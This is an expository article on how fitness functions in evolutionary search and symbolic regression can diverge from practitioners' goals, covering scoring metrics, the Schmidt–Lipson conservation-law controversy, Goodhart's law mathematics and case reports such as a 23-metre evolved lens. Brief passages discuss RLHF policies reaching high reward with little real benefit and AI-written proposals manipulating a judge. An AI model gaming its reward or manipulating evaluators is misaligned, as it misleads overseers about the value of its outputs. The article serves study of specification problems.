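# Fitness-function specification in applied machine learning: how a stated objective can diverge from what the practitioner wants

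## What a fitness function is and what it leaves out

A fitness function scores each candidate in an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modelled on biological selection, mutation and recombination. The candidates can be schedules, circuits, robot controllers, programs or equations. The algorithm makes new candidates from those with good scores and discards the rest, so over many rounds the population moves towards whatever the score measures.

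Specifying a fitness function means turning an aim, such as finding the law behind some measurements, into a score that a computer can calculate many thousands of times without help. The score can leave out part of the aim. The search may then return a candidate that scores very well but is not what the practitioner wanted.

*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) traces the method to John Holland and John Koza. Holland had formalised genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of symbols, by the 1960s. In 1992, Koza established genetic programming, which evolves programs directly, and showed that it could also find mathematical formulas.

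### One generation of the search

A run begins with a population of random candidates. The evaluator, meaning the code, data and any simulator that together compute the score, gives each candidate its fitness. The algorithm then selects parents. In a tournament, the most common selection scheme today, it draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Mutation creates offspring by changing a random part of one parent, and recombination (or crossover) does so by joining parts of two. The evaluator scores the offspring, they replace some of the old population, and the next generation starts. The run stops after a set number of generations or once a score passes some threshold.

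*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used open-source program that searches for formulas. By default, PySR runs 40 populations of 1,000 formulas in parallel, with some migration between them. The best formula in a tournament wins only with probability p. If it doesn't win, the program removes it from the tournament and gives the next best the same chance, so a weak candidate sometimes wins. Each new formula replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of formula. These mechanisms preserve variety but add no information about what the practitioner wants.

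### Formulas as trees

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits data by searching over the forms that a list of operators, variables and constants can make, usually with genetic programming. Ordinary regression fixes the form in advance, say d = at + b, and adjusts a and b.

Take a body falling from rest, with readings of 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 m after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The law is d = 4.9t². Drawn as a tree, it has operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends:

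```
      ×
     / \
  4.9   ×
       / \
      t   t
```

The program works from the bottom up, multiplying t by t and then the result by 4.9. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its tree, and this tree has five.

A mutation might replace one t with the constant 2, which gives 9.8t. Crossover replaces a subtree in one formula with a subtree from another. Suppose the population holds 12.6t, the best line through the origin, and crossover replaces its t with a t × t from another formula. The offspring is 12.6t², which has the right form but the wrong constant. Its typical error is 44 m, compared with 6.6 m for its parent, so it would lose a tournament to its parent despite having the better form. For this reason, Aldeia tunes constants before selection, and PySR regularly runs a standard numerical optimiser on the constants in its formulas. Here, tuning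 changes 12.6 to 4.9 and reduces the error to zero.

### Scores for a formula

The "typical error" above is the root mean square error, or RMSE. For n observations $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}.$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same units as the data, here metres. Many programs minimise its square, the mean squared error (MSE), which ranks candidates in the same order.

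R-squared compares a formula's errors with the spread of the data around their mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

R-squared is 1 for a perfect formula, 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for a worse one. *EGG-SR* (2025), a paper on symbolic regression with equivalent formulas, notes that R-squared equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the data. R-squared and RMSE therefore rank formulas in the same order on any one data set.

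Correlation fitness can disagree with both. It scores a formula by the square of

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2\,\sum_i (\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})^2}},$$

which measures how closely predictions and data follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Scale, offset and sign drop out. (Some papers write R² for this quantity too. The two agree for a least-squares straight line and can differ enormously otherwise.) *Active Learning in Genetic Programming* (2023) uses correlation during the search and then multiplies the winning formula by one constant and adds another to bring it into line with the data. The attraction is plain from the crossover example: 12.6t² would get a perfect score at once, with no tuning. Whether this beats RMSE in practice is a matter for experiment, and Aldeia favours RMSE.

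Here is how several formulas do on the three readings.

| Formula for d | Nodes | RMSE (m) | R-squared | Squared correlation | d at t = 0 | d at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.87 | 1 | 16.17 | 0 | undefined | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 12.6t | 3 | 6.59 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0 | 126 |
| 19.6t − 16.33 | 5 | 2.31 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −16.3 | 180 |
| 4.9t² | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 490 |
| t² | 3 | 22.29 | −0.90 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
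| 100 − t² | 5 | 75.04 | −20.5 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 4.9t² + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −6 | 994 |

The line d = 19.6t − 16.33 is the best-fitting straight line, and its R-squared of 0.98 looks like near-complete success. But it places the body 16.3 m above its starting point at the moment of release. After 10 seconds, it places the body about 180 m below that point, while the law gives 490 m.

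Squared correlation gives a perfect score to both t² and 100 − t² as formulas for the distance in metres that a body has fallen after t seconds. The second formula is wrong even about direction, since it has the body start 100 m down and rise. The final linear step corrects both, because 4.9t² and −4.9(100 − t²) + 490 are the same, correct law. Without that step, the second formula would keep both its perfect score and its error.

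### Error against complexity

The last row of the table fits every reading exactly but is useless, which is one reason most symbolic regression also counts complexity. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. With addition, subtraction and multiplication as the operators, the front for the falling body consists of 22.87, 12.6t and 4.9t². The straight line is not on the front because the law, 4.9t², also has five nodes and has a smaller error. The 17-node formula is not on it either, because the law fits equally well with fewer nodes.

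PySR returns the best formula found at each complexity, so someone must still choose among them. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), a particle-physics study, describes the program's selection criteria: one takes the formula with the lowest mean squared error, while another looks for a rapid drop in error with little added complexity. Description length, which counts the information needed to state a formula and its errors, combines error and complexity in a single number. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), on fluid mechanics, describes formulas on the Pareto front as robust and at minimal risk of overfitting. That seems too generous, because membership means only that no simpler formula fits as well. With noisy data, a long formula can be on the front because it fits the noise.

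Simplicity is also a stand-in for insight. Cranmer argues that the equation with the most insight is often one that balances accuracy with simplicity, rather than the most accurate one. Node count captures part of that, but a badly chosen weight on it can do harm. Suppose the fitness function adds a penalty of 3.5 m per node to the RMSE. The law now scores 17.5 and 12.6t scores 17.1, so the wrong formula gets the better score even though the data are perfect.

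### The loss function of a neural network

In gradient descent, a network's loss function plays the role of a fitness function, although there is no population. The loss L(θ) measures how far predictions fall from targets when the network's parameters are θ. Each training step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), a small move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training therefore reinforces whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the practitioner wants it. In *VERaiPHY*, a statistical guide for physicists, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) warn that better performance in the machine-learning sense does not automatically bring better science.

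Gradient descent requires a differentiable loss, whereas tournament selection requires only a way to tell which of two candidates did better. An evolutionary algorithm can therefore take its score from almost any program, including a flow simulator or a suite of software tests. Each such component is another place where the score can diverge from what the practitioner wants.

### Where the gaps open

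The intended goal, the stated objective, and the data or simulator are distinct. The intended goal is what the practitioner wants, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For the falling body, it is a law that holds at any time. The stated objective is what the fitness function rewards as coded and run, which here is a small error at t = 1, 2 and 3. The computer uses the data or simulator to evaluate that objective.

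An objective diverges from the goal when the scoring rule omits something that matters or gives it the wrong weight. Squared correlation omits sign and scale, and the penalty of 3.5 m per node weights length too heavily. Better readings would not fix either problem.

A score rewards agreement with whatever data is in the file, even when the data is wrong. If someone types the last reading as 441 instead of 44.1, the true law has an RMSE of 229 m, and the search will score better by reproducing the typo. How much damage this does depends on the score. Under squared error, the best constant is the mean of the readings, which the typo moves from 22.9 to 155. Under absolute error, it is the median, which stays at 19.6. Grosso and colleagues derive the mean squared error by assuming that all errors follow a bell curve of the same width, and a typo breaks that assumption. In tests on data with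 outliers, *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that mean and median absolute error generally beat squared error, with the median gaining the advantage as the number of outliers grew.

The data cover only some of the cases that matter to the goal. Any multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be added to the law without changing its predictions at the three measured times, t = 1, 2 and 3, so the resulting formulas all have the same error on those readings, however that error is measured. A simulator has the same weakness wherever it differs from the real system.

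The same problem arises easily with real falling objects, even when the equation is found without evolution. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) analysed ten balls, each dropped twice from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 m up, using sparse regression, which picks a few terms from a fixed list. For one basketball drop, the fitted equation was acceleration = −6.71 + 0.15v, with v negative on the way down. This makes gravity nearly a third too weak and means that air resistance speeds the ball up. The drag on that ball was hardly larger than the measurement error. The researchers also fitted models of increasing complexity, all of which matched the observed drops fairly well. When they extended the models to 15 seconds, the predictions diverged after six or seven seconds, and the most complicated golf-ball model went to infinity. None of the balls appeared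 to have reached terminal velocity before landing, so no score based on these drops could have tested a model at that speed.

### When the search is at fault

A disappointing result may mean that the search failed to find a good score, rather than that the objective was wrong. If practitioners know the answer they want, they can distinguish the two cases by scoring that answer with the same evaluator. If it scores better than what the search returned, the search fell short. If it ties or scores worse, the fault lies in the objective or the data.

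By this check, if a program minimises RMSE and can use multiplication but still returns the straight line, the search is at fault, because the law's RMSE is 0 and the line's is 2.31. The formula with the extra cubic term is a specification problem, because it ties with the law on RMSE and more searching would not help. The line also becomes a specification problem if the practitioner tells the program to stop at an R-squared of 0.95, because it then meets the stated objective.

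A flawed result can reflect both an incomplete search and an omission from the fitness function. Wang, Wagner and Rondinelli (2019), in *Symbolic regression in materials science*, evolved a formula for the free energy of a crystal, lanthanum nickelate, as a function of temperature and of the angle θ by which its atomic cages tilt. Tilts in opposite directions have equal energy, so the formula should contain only even powers of θ. The evolved formula fitted closely but included a term proportional to θ, with a coefficient of about −0.75 at 1,000 K, the top of the training range, and −12 at 3,000 K. The search missed the known formula that had generated the noiseless data, which would have had zero error. But the score also did not directly reward symmetry among the imperfect candidates that the search did find.

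The cause is less clear in their other example. Wang and colleagues gave the program measurements of how much of a copper sample had recrystallised over time, expecting the Avrami equation, y = 1 − exp(−ktⁿ). They ran it at several settings and picked by hand the formula closest to that equation. For the data taken at 102 °C, the closest was still a straight line, y = 0.1t − 0.081, which makes the recrystallised fraction negative at the start. They attributed the result to the line's simple form, with too few data points and a shallow slope as likely causes. When they set the program to fit 1 − y instead, it found the expected form, 1 − y = exp(−0.0045t³), from the same measurements. Written out for y, that formula needs about five more nodes than the line. At the penalties they used, 0.001 or 0.005 per node, the extra length adds between 0.005 and 0.025 to its penalty, on data that run from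 0 to 1. That may have been enough for the line to score better, or the first search may never have found the curve. Scoring both formulas under the original settings would show which.

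## What mathematics shows about selecting on a score

Selection cannot distinguish between candidates that have the same score. If other formulas score the same as the intended one, which one the search returns depends on its list of operators, its starting population, its preference for short formulas, or luck.

These classes are huge when the score depends only on errors at the data points. Take N points with distinct inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and any outputs $y_1,\dots,y_N$. For each point i, define

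$$\ell_i(x)=\prod_{j\neq i}\frac{x-x_j}{x_i-x_j}.$$

This polynomial has degree N − 1, equals 1 at $x_i$ and equals 0 at every other input in the data. The sum $P(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\ell_i(x)$ therefore passes through all N points, and its degree is at most N − 1. This works for any outputs. It fits a thousand lottery numbers as exactly as a thousand pendulum readings, so a perfect fit by a formula with a thousand adjustable constants is not evidence of a law. As with the falling body, infinitely many other formulas also fit the data perfectly.

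A short formula that fits the data is better evidence than a long one, because there are few short formulas. A five-node tree built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, one variable and adjustable constants has two possible shapes, nine choices of operators and eight ways to place the variable or constants at its leaves. That makes 144 forms, many of them equivalent. It is very unlikely that any of them would pass through a thousand unrelated points.

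### A search for conservation laws

Ties are harder to avoid when the data have no column of target values. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) used motion-tracking cameras to record masses on springs, a pendulum and a double pendulum (one pendulum hung from the end of another). They wanted genetic programming to find functions of the recorded variables that, like total energy, stay constant during the motion.

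Scoring such a function f by how little it varies over the recording, the obvious choice, would give a perfect score to f = 4.56, which contains no information about the pendulum. Banning constants would not be enough, because sin²x + cos²x always equals 1. Schmidt and Lipson also give the example of 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), which varies, but never by more than 0.01.

Their solution was to require that f also predict how fast one variable changes relative to another. Suppose the state has two variables, x and y, and f(x, y) stays constant. Small changes in the two must then cancel in their effect on f, which gives

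$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx+\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,dy=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dx}{dy}=-\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x}.$$

The program can estimate dx/dy from the recording and calculate the right-hand side from the formula. For a constant, both partial derivatives are zero, so the right-hand side is zero over zero and gives no prediction to score. The near-constant predicts that x stays still while y changes, but the recording contradicts this.

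A mass on a spring gives an example of a real law that passes the test. Let x be the mass's position, v its velocity and −kx its acceleration. Its energy per unit mass is ½v² + ½kx², so the predicted ratio dx/dv is −v/(kx). In the actual motion, x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −kx, which gives the same ratio.

The score is the negative of the average of log(1 + |d|), where d is the difference between the two ratios at each time step. A perfect score is zero. The logarithm limits the influence of moments when y hardly changes and the ratio becomes very large. Schmidt and Lipson wrote the formula's ratio without the minus sign and noted that changing signs can change which kind of law scores best.

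For each system, the search returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and the researchers chose among them by hand. In every experiment, accuracy jumped at a certain length, and the formula of that length was an exact law of mechanics. The search for the double pendulum took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, or seven to eight hours when the researchers seeded it with terms from simpler systems.

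The choice of recordings also affected the result. The search returned conservation of angular momentum when it had only fast, chaotic swings. That law is simpler than the energy law and nearly true when the motion is so fast that gravity hardly matters. The search returned small-angle approximations when it had only slow swings, and it reached the exact energy law only when it had both kinds.

### Why the published score is flat

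With more than two variables, the calculation has to allow for variables that change together. Schmidt and Lipson do this in their supporting material by linking variables in pairs. If x and y are linked, the derivative of f with respect to x includes the effect of the accompanying change in y, and the program takes the size of that change from the data.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that this step makes the score useless. Write r for the measured ratio dx/dy. The two derivatives are

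$$\frac{\delta f}{\delta y}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}+r\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\delta f}{\delta x}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{1}{r}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

The left-hand expression is r times the right-hand one, so their ratio is r for any f. Dividing them therefore only recovers the measured value that entered through the derivatives, and doesn't give an independent prediction.

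Suppose r is 2. A function with ∂f/∂x = 3 and ∂f/∂y = 5 gives 11/5.5 = 2, and a function with derivatives −1 and 7 gives 5/2.5 = 2. Every difference in the score is zero, so every function gets the perfect score unless its denominator is zero. The denominator is zero for a constant, but also for any function of x and y alone that really is conserved.

Schmidt and Lipson had worked through this calculation for the energy of the double pendulum. They found that the ratio simplified to the measured one and took this as confirmation that the method was correct. As Hillar and Sommer point out, any other function would have passed the same check. Negating one of the ratios doesn't fix the score either, because each difference then becomes 2|r| instead of zero, which still does not depend on f.

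### What score the program may have used

A flat score gives a search nothing to climb, and it is hard to believe that chance and a preference for short formulas produced the energy of a double pendulum. Hillar and Sommer therefore think that the program ran a different score from the published one. Their reconstruction keeps the ordinary partial derivatives and rewards functions for which

$$\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x}\pm\frac{dx/dt}{dy/dt}$$

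is close to zero for some pair of variables. If y is the velocity of x and the sign is plus, this amounts to

$$\dot y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}+y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=0,$$

where a dot means a rate of change over time. The Hamiltonian H, which is the total energy written in terms of positions and momenta, satisfies this condition. Hamilton's equations of motion make ∂H/∂y equal to y and ∂H/∂x equal to −ẏ, so the two terms cancel.

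But the condition also holds for g(H), where g is any differentiable function, because the chain rule multiplies both terms by the same factor, g′(H). H, H² and H³ − 7H therefore all get perfect scores. Hillar and Sommer saw no reason for the search to settle on H itself, except perhaps that the limit on formula size favours simple multiples of it. The tie is fairly harmless here, since every g(H) is conserved and a physicist would usually want the shortest formula.

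The minus sign leads to the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. If the kinetic energy is a plain sum of terms ½mv², the condition reduces to Newton's second law, so the Lagrangian satisfies it. The derivation fails for the double pendulum, whose kinetic energy also contains a product of the two angular velocities, ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Hillar and Sommer suggest that this may be why Schmidt and Lipson found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian.

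Because of that same product, the reconstructed score would not have given the true energy law a perfect mark on the double pendulum, the hardest system in the 2009 paper. If the masses are equal, the arms are one metre long and the motion is recorded as angles and angular velocities, the problem appears when both arms are horizontal. The left-hand side of the plus-sign condition for the energy is then −9.8ω₂ for the upper arm and +9.8ω₂ for the lower. The two cancel, as conservation of energy requires, but neither is zero by itself.

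The supporting material allows a reading that would. It mentions two linked pairs for a system with four variables. Suppose the program compares x with y but links x to a third variable, z, and y to a fourth, w. Then

$$\dot x\,\frac{\delta f}{\delta x}+\dot y\,\frac{\delta f}{\delta y}=\frac{df}{dt},$$

and the formula's ratio equals −dx/dy exactly when f is conserved. With the sign reversed, this score is not flat, and the energy of a double pendulum passes. Hillar and Sommer's proof covers only the case where x and y are linked to each other, which is the case in Schmidt and Lipson's worked example. This reading has a gap as well: it does not explain the Lagrangian that Schmidt and Lipson reported for two coupled masses, because a Lagrangian is not generally conserved. They wrote that they used "variations" of the published formula with altered signs, and different runs may have used different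 scores.

### Scores built from the equations of motion

Hillar and Sommer's own proposal is to put Hamilton's equations directly into the score. For each coordinate $x_i$, a candidate f loses marks in proportion to the logarithm of its total violation:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\left(1+\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial \dot x_i}-\dot x_i\right|+\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\ddot x_i\right|\right).$$

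The outer sum runs over the N time steps. A constant now fails because its derivative with respect to velocity is zero, which doesn't match the nonzero velocity. H² also fails because its derivatives are 2H times the required values. This leaves only the energy, to which any constant can be added.

This was tested on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of a mass on a spring, with candidates of the form αv² + βxv² + γx². The best score was at α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3, which matches the form of the energy. The reconstructed score was also best at those values, but the published 2009 score was flat across the same candidates, as the proof predicts.

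The new score applies less widely than it may appear to, because it treats velocity as momentum. This works for a single mass if energy is measured per unit of mass. In the double pendulum example, however, the derivative of the energy with respect to ω₁ is 2ω₁ + ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) rather than ω₁, so the correct law fails under this score. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that the method needs measurements in suitable coordinates.

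They also propose a score for Lagrangians, based on how well a candidate satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equations, the equations of motion in Lagrangian form. Those equations involve only derivatives of the candidate, so every term is zero for a constant. A constant therefore gets a perfect score for any system, and so does xv for a single coordinate. A practitioner using this score as written would have to exclude the same trivial answers that Schmidt and Lipson set out to avoid.

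### Whether the search assumed any physics

The 2009 paper states that the program found its laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer answer that this appears to be false, because any version of the score that works has a consequence of Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law built into it. They submitted their criticism to *Science*, which rejected it. A bibliography of genetic programming lists an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2009), and a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2010) repeated the claim almost word for word, and Hillar and Sommer repeated their objection two years later.

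Algebra shows that the published formula is flat when x and y are linked, but the published text leaves open which score the program ran. The argument about prior knowledge depends partly on which score it was, and is strongest for Lagrangians, where the reconstructed score is Newton's second law. For the energy of a system with one coordinate, Hillar and Sommer's objection seems overstated. Their plus-sign condition then combines only df/dt = 0 and the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position, and a score can encode both without encoding mechanics.

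Even so, "without any prior knowledge" is too strong, because people had decided what kind of answer would count. Schmidt and Lipson report that they could steer the kind of law the program found by choosing the variables. Positions alone led to the circle on which a pendulum moves, velocities to energy laws, and accelerations to equations of motion. They also supplied sine and cosine as building blocks. When they removed both, the search approximated the cosine in the pendulum's energy with a polynomial. Still, nobody gave the program the energy of a double pendulum, and finding it was a real achievement.

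### Picking the best of many

A score that does separate candidates can still separate them partly by the wrong thing. A simple model writes

score = value + error,

where value measures how well a candidate serves the intended goal, and error is whatever else moves the score. Suppose that value and error are independent across candidates and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

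The variances add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error enter the sum in the same way, so each supplies half of that score on average. The winner's value is therefore about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the most valuable candidate.

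More generally, value's average share of the winning score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})},$$

which equals ρ², the squared correlation between value and score. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the share falls to a fifth. The winner then scores 7.2 instead of 4.6, but its value is only 1.4 instead of 2.3. A worse evaluator produces a more impressive winning score.

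*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, applies the same split to the best of N candidates. The winning score grows roughly as √(2 ln N), and a share ρ² of that growth is real improvement while 1 − ρ² is waste. When errors are normally distributed, a larger search therefore keeps increasing the winner's value, but more and more slowly. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a value of about 3.4.

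### When errors have heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are rare but more likely than under a normal distribution. Suppose value is distributed as before, but the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number e with probability 1/e³. The standard deviation of this error is 0.87, which is smaller than in the normal case. But the largest error is typically around 10 among 1,000 candidates and around 100 among a million, while the largest value rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. As the number of candidates grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the candidate with the largest error. Error is independent of value, so that candidate is close to average in value.

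| Candidates | Winner's value, normal error | Typical largest heavy-tailed error | Winner's value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 100 | about 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a search a thousand times larger finds a candidate with a tenth of the value. Bugs in an evaluator could plausibly produce errors like this, because most candidates never trigger the bug and the few that do can receive almost any score.

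*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the difference through the most likely way to reach a very high total of value plus error. Under a normal distribution, each further step is much less likely than the one before, so the most likely combination is a moderate amount of each. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, a single huge error is more likely than a fairly large amount of both. For tails that fall off like $e^{-x^c}$, the change comes at c = 1, the exponential distribution.

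### Published analyses of Goodhart's law

This is a mathematical version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The law's familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, used the value-plus-error model to analyse how score and value correlate among only the top-scoring candidates. They considered several distributions, assuming in most cases that value and error are independent. When both are normal, the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When value is bounded and error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero beyond some threshold, and further selection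 is useless. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, where value is bounded and error follows a power law, as in the 1/e³ example, the correlation becomes negative. Average value first rises with selection and then drops sharply, eventually to where it would have been with no selection. If value has the heavier tail, however, the score becomes an excellent guide to value among the top candidates.

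They also suggest a rough rule for errors with heavy tails, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies keeping only about the top half. Keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and keeping one candidate in 1,000 requires about 0.9999995. Evolutionary searches routinely pick one formula out of millions, and if their errors have heavy tails, no realistic correlation would make that safe. The rule is far too strict if the errors are normally distributed.

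Selecting on a score can keep raising value even as the correlation between score and value vanishes among the top candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign", and the normal example above is an instance of it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, draws on the same distinction between useless and harmful selection and also treats the tail of the error as decisive.

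Similar results hold for neural networks trained on a learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained to produce answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to human judgements. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward errors are light-tailed, loosening that penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high real utility. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, when the errors are heavy-tailed there are always policies with a very high reward, a low penalty and little real benefit.

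"Catastrophic" here means that selecting on the score gives a result no better than not selecting at all. One reader of the Alignment Forum post objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. But an evolutionary search starts from a population of random formulas, so doing no better than that is a complete failure.

### If value and error are related

The independence of error and value is the assumption most likely to fail. If a formula exploits a simulator's numerical instability, the exploit gives it a large positive error and probably also a low value. Another commenter on the post made the same point about AI-written proposals, arguing that a sufficiently manipulative proposal would not mislead a judge in the way that random noise does.

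Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. For normal variables with covariance c between value and error, they find that value's share of a very high score approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})+c}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})+2c}.$$

They state this for the case in which value varies more than error, where the share is always positive and selection always helps. When error varies more than value, the share can be negative. For example, if value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the share is −¼, so value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of score. Normal errors are therefore safe only if they are small or not too strongly correlated with low value.

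They also construct an example with heavy-tailed errors in which low-value candidates tend to have the largest errors, and strong selection drives value to its minimum. In this example, a lighter tail speeds the decline, the reverse of the usual pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. The average value of the selected candidates then falls without limit.

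Making an evaluator more accurate can lower the value of the candidate it selects. An example from the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* begins with a standard normal value and an independent normal error of standard deviation 2. Strong enough selection on their sum then yields arbitrarily high value. If the error is removed for every candidate whose value is above 1 or below −1, nearly all the highest scores go to candidates between those values, because only they can still be overestimated. With more search, the winner's value then approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The commenter thought it would approach 0, but among the candidates who can still be overestimated, those with higher values need less error to reach a top score.

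In a small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, one wrong constant in an evaluator has such an effect. A program recommends content, represented by a single number, to a user whose taste drifts towards what the program has already shown. The goal is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The evaluator simulates the same user, but with a taste that drifts less easily, because it uses 50 for a constant whose true value is 5. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the evaluator's score and the true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any setting was 56,539. The gap is probably this large partly because the satisfaction formula has a very sharp peak. A recommendation that matches the user's taste exactly gives a satisfaction of 100,000 in one round, and one that misses by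 0.1 gives about 100.

An evolutionary run also differs from picking the best of N independent draws. Offspring inherit much of their parents' structure, and with it the errors in their parents' scores, so a million evaluations contain far fewer than a million independent errors. But once the search finds a candidate with a large favourable error, it varies that candidate and selects the variants that score higher still. The model therefore can't predict how much value a particular run will lose.

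Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several imperfect scores. In the normal model, averaging four evaluators with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the value of the best of 1,000 candidates from 2.3 to 2.9. Averaging does not reduce errors that the evaluators share, so four simulators with the same wrong constant would all give a high score to the same bad design.

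## Case reports of evolved solutions that met the score and missed the goal

People who work with evolutionary algorithms have long swapped stories about scores that went wrong, but have seldom published them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists and published 27 of them, told by the people who had run the experiments, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018; journal version 2020). More than half of the anecdotes describe good solutions that nobody expected, or results that resemble something in biology. In the others, the search raised the score without producing what the researcher wanted, for reasons ranging from a missing requirement to a bug in a simulator.

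### Requirements missing from the score

In 1990, the organisers of a lens design conference asked attendees to design a system of four lenses in ordinary glass, with a focal length of 100 mm, that blurred light of a single colour as little as possible. The score was the size of the blur spot, averaged over three angles of incoming light. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reprints the rules, which required glass at least 2 mm thick but set "no upper limit on the size of the lens". The 11 best entries were all variants of two designs, which the organisers concluded were probably the best possible.

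In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) presented an evolved lens design with a blur of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than that of the best design from 1990. The design was also 23 metres long, which they marked with an exclamation mark on a slide for the Humies awards. Their written entry for the awards presents the design as a win over human experts and leaves out its length.

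Lehman and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the evolved design is better by a factor of two and one of its lenses is over 20 metres thick. The factor of two doesn't match the slides, and may come from a second lens that the same team evolved.

Whether the long lens was a failure is debatable. The organisers had stated that size didn't matter, so the 23-metre design wins by their rules, and its only failing is that it is impractical to build. A size limit would also have done little harm to the results. In earlier runs with a genetic algorithm, Beaulieu and colleagues capped every piece of glass and every gap at 250 mm, and the best design still had 23% less blur than the best human one. When they refined that design with genetic programming, the advantage grew to 34%. Based on their listed dimensions, the refined design measures about 59 cm from the first surface to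 the image, compared with 34 cm for the human design.

The team's second lens is more worrying because it met a detailed specification and its defect did not show in its score. The task was a real imaging lens design that experts at Canada's National Optics Institute had already completed in about 40 hours. The specification covered sharpness, total length and the diameter of each piece, among other things. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* that the evolved lens met it with about half the blur of the experts' design. They then simulated 20 copies of each lens with small manufacturing errors, such as 0.1 mm in the thickness of a piece.

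| | Experts' lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in blur | 300% | 850% |
| Largest increase in blur | 500% | 1,900% |
| Blur that half of all copies would stay under | 25 µm | 34 µm |
| Blur that 90% of copies would stay under | 32 µm | 63 µm |

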